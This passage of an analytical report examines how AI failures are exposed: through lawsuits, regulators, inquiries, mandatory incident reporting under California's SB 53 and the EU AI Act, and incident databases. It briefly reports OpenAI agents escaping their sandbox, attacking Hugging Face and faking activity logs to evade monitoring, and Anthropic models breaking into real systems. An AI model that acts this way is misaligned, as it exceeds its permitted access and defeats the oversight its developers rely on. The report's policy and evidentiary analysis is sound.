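The messages support what insiders told the Wall Street Journal in 2025, but they are other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, which are weaker evidence than an email from him would be. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The verdict mainly concerned the social networks, so it did not settle the dispute over chatbots.

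Court filings have also exposed Meta's research on social media. In November 2025 lawyers for US school districts released a filing about a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta had ended the project without publishing the result. One employee worried that this would look like tobacco companies keeping their research to themselves. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

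Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a more commercial company made some of its internal affairs public. In sworn testimony released in 2025, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written accusing chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever conceded that much of his information came from another executive. The testimony was about how Altman ran the company, not a failure of ChatGPT, but it shows that discovery can reach confidential discussions at the top of an AI developer.

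### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

A transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote, but the plaintiff also has to show that it probably caused the harm. In American cases about drugs and chemicals, courts often ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk. The reasoning uses relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among people exposed to the product divided by the rate among similar people who were not:

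probability that the product caused a given case ≈ (RR − 1)/RR

Suppose that 3 in 100,000 users of a chatbot die by suicide in a year, compared with 2 in 100,000 similar people who don't use it. The relative risk is 1.5, so the chatbot would account for about one in three of the deaths among its users. A family relying on these figures alone could not show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their relative's death, even though it would have caused some of the deaths.

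Nobody seems to have reliable figures of this kind for chatbots. Families therefore rely on what the chatbot wrote and what the user did next, which can be more persuasive than a statistic but can still leave the cause uncertain. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. One of Mathias's paintings has a message about "the flourishing mind" on the back. The overlap suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking, but doesn't show how much they contributed to his death.

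A family that sues may have to expose its private life, because defendants will look for other causes of the harm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the cases about social media and teenagers' mental health have argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

### Arbitration, privacy and settlement

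Many products' terms of use send disputes to arbitration, a private process with no jury and little public record. One mother told the Senate in 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration and had argued that its liability was limited to $100. Such clauses don't always keep a case out of court. A child can often cancel a contract, and someone attacked by a user never agreed to the terms. A judge also refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. State attorneys general are not bound by users' contracts, which is one reason their suits are valuable for exposing failures.

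Stored conversations are excellent evidence, but they contain users' private information. In the newspapers' copyright case, OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Two judges rejected the narrower plan, the National Law Review reports. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant emails. The comparison has some merit, because the users had no part in the dispute. Removing names and restricting access reduce the risk to them, but people often identify themselves in what they write.

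Evidence can also disappear before anyone sees it. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are the newspapers' accusations, not findings by the court.

Settlements probably prevent more disclosure than sealing orders do. A company has the strongest reason to settle just before a trial, when its documents and executives are about to appear in public. TikTok settled the first of the social media cases as the trial was about to begin, and Snap had settled the week before. Neither disclosed the terms, according to Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026). Families have good reasons to settle, since a trial is painful, expensive and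 easy to lose. A state can more easily insist on publishing the documents, as Minnesota did.

### Lawsuits and the five tests

A lawsuit can be the first public report of an individual tragedy. The public learned how Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine had used chatbots from their parents' lawsuits. But somebody has to suspect the product before suing, and the dangers of tobacco and the faults in Horizon first came to light in other ways. In the fraud study, too, law firms were seldom the first to expose a case.

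A judgment after a full trial is among the strongest forms of proof, because each side could challenge the other's evidence. The Horizon ruling helped overturn criminal convictions. No lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot seems to have reached a comparable ruling yet, so the central claims against Character.AI and OpenAI remain allegations.

Lawsuits have revealed little about how common chatbot failures are, though discovery could change that. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 20 times in a random sample of 20 million. An expert could use the sample to estimate the failure's rate, and a judge could allow that figure to be published without the conversations. The states could ask for a sample in their lawsuits similar to the one in the copyright case, which is not about safety.

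Discovery is probably the best way to learn what a company knew. Unlike a leaker, a company under a court order has to hand over everything relevant that the law doesn't protect, including papers that help its own case.

Companies often change a product soon after someone sues, before any ruling. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines filed their complaint. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, but by then a federal regulator was also investigating companion chatbots. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, days before the New Mexico papers came out. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

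## Regulators, public inquiries and hearings

A regulator can often demand a company's documents as soon as it opens an inquiry, whereas a plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first. Depending on its legal powers, a regulator may also inspect premises, question staff under oath or suspend a licence. Lying to officials can be a crime, and in the United States a knowingly false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison.

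### From a complaint to a published finding

1. Something prompts the inquiry, such as a complaint, a news story, a report that the law requires, or a tip from another agency.
2. Officials check whether the law covers the problem. Many complaints fail here, so it helps to name the rule that the company may have broken.
3. They order the company to preserve evidence and hand it over.
4. They compare the documents with logs, inspections and witnesses' accounts.
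5. The company usually gets a chance to answer the accusations before officials reach a conclusion.
6. Officials publish a finding, an order or a report, often with trade secrets and personal details removed. They may instead settle or close the case without explaining what they found.

Most of the inquiries below began after someone else had raised the alarm. In the fraud study, too, regulators were usually not the first to do so. Official bodies are more useful for investigating suspected failures than for discovering new ones.

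### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

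Cruise met several regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, later wrote that it had seen video only up to the first stop and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave an explanation that partly reconciles the two accounts. Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The staff already knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The firm, which Cruise was paying, blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set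 out to deceive anyone.

Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also left out the dragging, and a bad connection cannot explain that omission. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and a California regulator $112,500.

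Those fines total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. The DMV suspended them on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and publicly disclosed the dragging in its order. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

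Bystanders and the press knew about the crash that night, but the regulator revealed the part that Cruise had left out. That part might have taken much longer to come out if Cruise had dealt with only one agency. Anyone reporting a failure to officials should therefore consider sending the same evidence to every agency with a role, and officials should ask for the original file instead of watching a presentation.

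### Dutch parents and a hidden risk score

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit. For years it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and made them repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used software to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Staff who checked the high-scoring applications were not told why they had scored high.

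Parents could see that their payments had stopped, but not that software had helped select them. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began fighting for a group of affected families in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then pursued the story with help from members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten.

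Only official bodies could show what had happened inside the tax office. In July 2020 the data-protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality in its risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. That November a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, testified that she had warned her superiors in 2017 that they were acting wrongly and should compensate parents.

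The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, six years after González Pérez took up the case. The government resigned in January 2021. Officials have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The software was only partly to blame, because the rule that parents had to repay the full amount came from officials and judges who interpreted the law harshly.

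### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

That method invents debts for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The total is $19,500, so the scheme assumes $750 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the false debt is:

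13 × 0.5 × ($750 − $150) = $3,900

The person had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before.

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would be unlawful unless the law changed. The public learned of the problem from recipients, who began sharing their stories online around the end of 2016 under the slogan #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish such decisions and the government did not appeal, so other recipients had no ruling to rely on.

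Official inquiries can also fail. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not settle whether the scheme was legal. A later royal commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, heard more than 100 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It published the early legal warnings and traced how officials had set them aside. The report came more than six years after the online campaign began and almost four years after the government's concession, too late to stop the scheme.

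### Chatbots: the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm to children before and after release, and enforce age limits. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

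The answers could show how often chatbots harm young users and what the companies had measured, two of the largest gaps in what the public knows about them. But so far the FTC appears to have published only the questions and the names of the companies. Its earlier 6(b) study of social media and video services took 45 months, from December 2020 to September 2024. At that pace, a report on the chatbot study would appear in June 2029.

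A hearing is much faster. On 16 September 2025, five days after the FTC announced its orders, a Senate subcommittee heard from Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. Raine and Garcia had each lost a son, and Doe's son had needed residential care after using Character.AI. Their testimony became public immediately, but their lawsuits had already set out most of the facts. No company executive testified, so the senators learned little about what the companies had known.

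Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would apply stricter rules to teenagers. The timing suggests the hearing had some influence, although the Raines' lawsuit and the FTC's orders were also pressuring the company. In October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

### Inquiries into Grok

Officials reacted quickly to Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 because the images were public and newspapers had already counted some of them. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, four days before X announced its broader restrictions. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. French prosecutors, who had been investigating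 X since 2025, searched its Paris offices on 3 February.

Regulators' inquiries varied in scope because the laws differed. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but said in February that it was not investigating xAI's separate Grok service because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. Its inquiry therefore left out the nude images that people made in the Grok app and on the Grok website.

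The opening of an inquiry does not prove anything about what xAI knew, and findings can take years. For example, the European Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 over matters such as misleading verification badges and fined the company €120 million in December 2025.

### New duties to report AI incidents

An inquiry can't begin until somebody notices a failure. A duty to report requires the company, which often knows about the failure before anyone else, to disclose it. California and the European Union have both created such duties for AI, but with high thresholds for what must be reported.

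California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces its text:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, in the same narrow sense that limits the law's whistleblower protection, causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
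- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report them, and a voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines for those developers.

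| | California, SB 53 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread rights breaches | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for infrastructure |
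| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public-safety agency for the 24-hour reports | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public may see | A yearly anonymised summary | Nothing by right | Nothing by right |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems to dates as late as August 2028, so there is little reporting by providers of those systems to examine.

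California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for reports under SB 53. Members of the public can also use it, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's reports optional, so someone with serious evidence has reason to report it elsewhere as well.

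No report or summary under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a schedule of reports owed to the legislature. The summary will leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets or security.

It isn't clear whether the state has received any reports. At a hearing on 10 August, a legislator asked Jonathan Snow of the emergency office whether any had reached the portal, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he did not mention any reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports.

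### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

Snow, an official, told the hearing that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations. The harm requirement applies to three of the law's four kinds of incident, but the fourth, deception of the developer, requires no injury. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggests, because it applies only to tests meant to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability.

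The fourth kind might therefore have applied. Mission Local notes that, according to METR's later investigation, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. That finding came out on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony. OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the law doesn't define how large an increase is material. Snow did not explain which part of the test the incident did not meet.

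Companies' voluntary disclosures revealed more than legally required reporting did. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from the companies' public statements, not from reports required by law. Developers that have announced nothing may have had no such incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

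OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports one expert's view that this could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals would find the costs harder to bear. The change could still be a good idea whatever the motive, because OpenAI's own agents had shown that serious harm can occur before a model's release.

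### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked California state agencies how to strengthen the law. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he requested advice on making a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, including those that large developers had recently disclosed.

California published its recommendations on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent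 hack* (2026) reports.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Expanding what companies must report would help officials but would not by itself help the public, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. Any benefit to the public would depend partly on whether the bill changes that exemption.

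### What cars and aircraft suggest

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it publishes the data. Its first release covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them reported by Tesla. These counts can't show which company's cars were most dangerous, because Tesla had many more cars with driver assistance on the road, and its cars transmit crash data automatically, while some other makers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA also did not have the miles driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate.

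The figures are still far more useful than an anonymous total, because readers can see which company was involved, check individual crashes against police reports or news stories, and notice when a known crash is missing.

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The space agency NASA runs a separate system where pilots and other staff can confidentially report mistakes and near misses, and it removes names before publishing the reports. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally won't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

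The NASA system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took it over in 1976.

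SB 53 would not have covered a near miss by an AI model equivalent to the United crew's, since three of its four categories require actual harm.

### Confidential or public reports

The best argument for confidentiality is that people report more when they have less to fear. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible. The prospect of a fine can deter people from filing the reports that others would learn from. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary, and note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff. One study they cite estimated that reports captured 91 percent of aircraft collisions with wildlife.

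Secrecy also keeps technical details from attackers, which is one of the companies' better arguments against leaks.

But these arguments justify keeping only some details of a report secret. They also apply less to SB 53, which makes reporting compulsory and imposes fines that, according to the law firm O'Melveny, the attorney general enforces. Developers covered by the law therefore get the secrecy meant to encourage voluntary candour, even though they have to report anyway.

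Public reports let outsiders catch problems that officials miss. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan said that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what SB 53 would produce. The law's yearly summary will contain only totals. If it lists four losses of control, readers won't know whether four companies had one each or one company had all four, which customers need to know when choosing between products.

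A reasonable compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the date, the type of failure, the harm and the remedy within a few months, and to withhold the technical method until a fix exists. KQED points out that California already makes hacked companies disclose thefts of personal data, but no comparable rule covers AI models that escape. Individual employees could also report near misses confidentially, preferably to a body that cannot fine anyone.

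Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. California's choices about publication may therefore affect what people in other states can see.

### Official bodies and the five tests

Official bodies are seldom the first to reveal a failure. Recipients, parents, lawyers and journalists exposed the Dutch and Australian schemes, and users and the press exposed Grok's images. The DMV's order on Cruise is a partial exception, because it was the first to reveal one crucial fact. Reporting requirements could produce more exceptions, but only if the reports become public.

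Regulators, public inquiries and hearings are very good at establishing facts because they can compare sworn testimony with original documents. But their conclusions depend on the evidence they receive. Cruise withheld an important fact from several agencies for days, and Australian officials prevented an ombudsman from reaching the truth for years.

Regulators, public inquiries and hearings have more power than any other outside channel to find out how common a failure is. A government can count every debt it issued, and a regulator can make a whole industry report in the same format. NHTSA's crash data show that the regulator also has to collect the number of miles driven or, for chatbots, the number of conversations. The FTC could request the number of conversations for companion chatbots.

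Inquiries are about as good as lawsuits at showing what an organisation knew. The Robodebt commission published legal advice from before the scheme began, and Dutch legislators heard from an adviser whose superiors had ignored her warning. No official body has yet published anything comparable about a chatbot.

The effect on the organisation depends on which powers officials use. California regulators took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads in about three weeks by suspending its permit. The scheme that the Australian commission examined had already ended. Many Dutch parents were still waiting for compensation years after their government resigned.

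## What incident databases show about who exposes AI failures

Famous cases such as Cruise, Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal can't show how often each channel is the first to expose a failure. Measuring that requires counting many failures, as Dyck and colleagues did for corporate fraud. The largest collections of AI failures are the public incident databases, but their founders designed them to help others learn from past failures, not to record who found each one.

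### The three main catalogues

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies cases | Volunteers and editors, mostly from news articles | The public and editors, mostly from news articles | An automated news feed |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards") |
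| Who merges duplicates | Editors | Editors | A language model |
| Size | Case numbers up to 1470 by the end of April 2026 | 622 entries about events of 2023 and 2024 alone, by September 2024 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026 |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit a case after happening to read about it. They can also send in court filings, academic papers and social media posts.

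Editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the Dutch benefits scandal as a hard case, because editors could treat it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The database lists it once, so a scandal with tens of thousands of victims adds as much to the total as a single car crash.

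The AIAAIC Repository also covers disputes in which no system malfunctioned. One entry concerns more than 56,000 South Korean parents who opposed the introduction of AI textbooks.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that relies mostly on language models to process news reports. A news service groups articles about the same event, and one model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. To catch duplicates, the system finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one's, and another model decides whether to merge the new entry with any of them.

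The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so later articles will probably become a separate entry. A family often sues months after a death, so one death can produce several "incidents". Mengesha and colleagues, studying chatbots and self-harm, found 85 matching entries in the monitor for 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but it does not necessarily cover six times as many failures.

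### Working out who found a failure

Most entries in the three catalogues cite a news article, but the journalist may not have found the failure. The article could rest on a user's screenshot, a lawsuit or a leaked memo. The person who submitted the case to the database is even less likely to have found it. Richards and colleagues note that the most active submitters to the AI Incident Database are current or former editors.

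To find out who exposed a failure, researchers therefore have to trace how it came to light. They can adapt the fraud study's method to AI in five steps.

1. Decide exactly which fact became public. A chatbot's behaviour and its maker's knowledge of that behaviour may have different sources, so code them separately.
2. Trace the earliest public report. Follow links and attributions backwards, and search in the language of the country where the failure happened.
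3. Name the person or body whose evidence the report rests on. This is the newspaper only if its own reporters gathered it.
4. Record later sources separately, with dates. Note who confirmed the failure, who measured it and who showed what the company knew.
5. Ask a second person to code the case without seeing the first result. Allow "unknown" as an answer.

The table applies these steps to three familiar cases. Meta's takes up two rows because two different facts came out.

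| What became public | Earliest known report | Whose evidence | Later sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI recommended glue on pizza | Social media posts | Users | Reporters who repeated the search, then Google |
| Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors | *Wall Street Journal* | The newspaper's own tests | Meta, which disputed only how typical the tests were |
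| Meta had decided to allow romantic role-play | *Wall Street Journal* | Meta employees | Leaked rules, then messages released by a court |
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's notice | Hugging Face's logs | OpenAI, then METR and Redwood Research |

A count based on news outlets would attribute both Meta findings to the *Wall Street Journal* and miss the employees. Deciding whom to credit for the tests also required a judgement. Insiders had tipped off the newspaper, but its reporters produced the published evidence of the chatbot's behaviour, so they should get the credit for that finding, with a note that a tip prompted the tests.

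### The study of 202 incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* contains the most direct count so far of who exposes AI failures. The researchers began with 210 entries in the AIAAIC Repository that had a privacy or ethics label and concerned events from 2023 and 2024. They removed 11 duplicates and three entries with no verified harm or public concern, then added six newer cases. Two researchers coded who had first revealed each of the resulting 202 incidents, and they could credit more than one source per incident.

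According to the study's preprint of March 2025, which the researchers later revised for a journal, the sources were:

- outside investigators and authorities, including journalists, in 108 incidents (53 percent)
- victims and the general public in 76 (38 percent)
- organisations that developed or used the AI, or held the data involved, in 13 (6 percent)
- insiders and security researchers in 5 (2 percent)
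- unknown in 14 (7 percent).

The researchers call victims and the public the largest of the four groups, but by their own counts, outside investigators are a much larger group. Victims and the public come first only if journalists, authorities and independent researchers are counted separately.

AI developers revealed just six incidents, and whistleblowers three. One whistleblower accused a maker of self-driving vehicles of putting growth ahead of safety.

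Outside investigators were the main source for failures that the people affected could hardly have noticed, such as organisations secretly reusing personal data in AI products. In one case, a regional police force had secretly tested analytics software on real citizens' data. This fits the idea that who exposes a failure depends on how visible it is. But the preprint's breakdown by type contains at least one error. For one type, it lists 37 incidents revealed by victims and the public, but only 30 incidents in total.

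The sample also leaves out many relevant cases. The researchers checked 20 entries without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 met their definitions. If the same share holds for all 412 unlabelled entries, the study missed about 247 incidents, more than it included. The researchers thought the extra cases looked similar to those in the sample, but 20 entries are too few to show whether the missed incidents had similar sources.

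About 37 percent of the 202 incidents led to a penalty, an investigation, a correction or some other remedy. Developers took corrective measures in 20 cases. The preprint does not break these results down by who revealed the incident, so it can't show which channel most often leads to change. The data are public, so someone else could make that comparison.

Evidence from the AI Incident Database also suggests that companies volunteer little information about AI failures. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports for the 48 incidents with recorded responses and found that 97 percent did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Many were reactions from victims or legislators, or quotes that journalists had obtained. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had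 posted racist messages within a day of its launch.

### AI incidents beside corporate fraud

The next table compares the 202 AI incidents with the 216 corporate frauds. The percentages are shares of all cases, including those companies disclosed themselves. The AI column adds up to more than 202 because some incidents had several sources.

| Who revealed it | AI incidents | Corporate frauds |
|---|---|---|
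| Victims and the public (for fraud: clients, competitors and shareholders) | 76 (38%) | 12 (6%) |
| Media | 49 (24%) | 20 (9%) |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 (23%) | 30 (14%) |
| Independent researchers and fact-checkers (for fraud: analysts, auditors, short sellers and law firms) | 22 (11%) | 64 (30%) |
| The organisations involved | 13 (6%) | 64 (30%) |
| Employees | 3 (1%) | 26 (12%) |
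| Security researchers | 2 (1%) | None |
| Unknown | 14 (7%) | None |

The two samples are not strictly comparable. The fraud study started from lawsuits, which did not depend on who exposed the fraud. The AI study started from a catalogue built mostly on news reports, so failures that never reached the press were unlikely to be included. This probably inflates the share of AI failures credited to the media.

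The studies also used different methods to identify who exposed each case. Dyck and colleagues searched the press for each fraud's original source, while the AI researchers relied on the repository's description of each incident, which may not mention an employee who tipped off a reporter.

The kinds of wrongdoing also differ. All the frauds involved alleged misconduct by a company that was hiding something. In the AI sample, 78 incidents (39 percent) involved fake or non-consensual images, impersonation or similar content, often made by someone misusing a tool. The victim of a fake nude image may see it before the tool's maker knows it exists. Some other entries, such as the South Korean textbooks, involved no secret.

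Even so, missing credits probably do not explain the whole gap for employees. To match their 12 percent share of the frauds, employees would have to be the real source of about 21 more AI incidents, equal to 43 percent of those credited to the media. That is possible, but only if insiders very often went uncredited in the catalogue.

A difference in legal duties may explain the gap for companies. A listed company must correct false accounts, and new managers may be glad to blame their predecessors. AI developers mostly have no comparable duty to tell the public about a failure.

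### Which failures the catalogues miss

Submissions to the AI Incident Database come almost entirely from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues. The editors are trying to correct this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 cases added between February and April 2026, including older incidents that had been missing from the database, especially those reported in other languages.

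These late additions also make recent trends unreliable. If a database lists 300 incidents for 2024 and 250 for 2025, the apparent fall could vanish once editors finish adding cases from 2025. Anyone comparing years should check when editors added each incident as well as when it happened.

Incident databases are much more likely to record dramatic harm than slow harm. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender could replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

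Big technology companies had developed or deployed the AI in 35 percent of the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, and 41 of the incidents were Tesla crashes. This high share could be because journalists concentrate on famous companies, but these companies also have the most users, so their products would account for many reported incidents even if journalists paid equal attention to every company.

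The interests of a few submitters can shape the data too. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, is not a reliable measure of public interest. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

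Chatbots now attract attention that hidden scoring systems rarely get. TIME reports that incidents involving people's interactions with AI, including delusions linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025, while reports of discrimination fell. AI systems may have discriminated less, but the fall in reports is weak evidence of this because people can rarely tell when a scoring system has discriminated against them.

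The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. The share of coverage grew for some themes, shrank for others, and rose and fell for the rest. A theme's share can shrink even as the number of reports about it grows. For example, if reports of discrimination rise from 100 out of 500 to 150 out of 1,000, their share falls from 20 to 15 percent.

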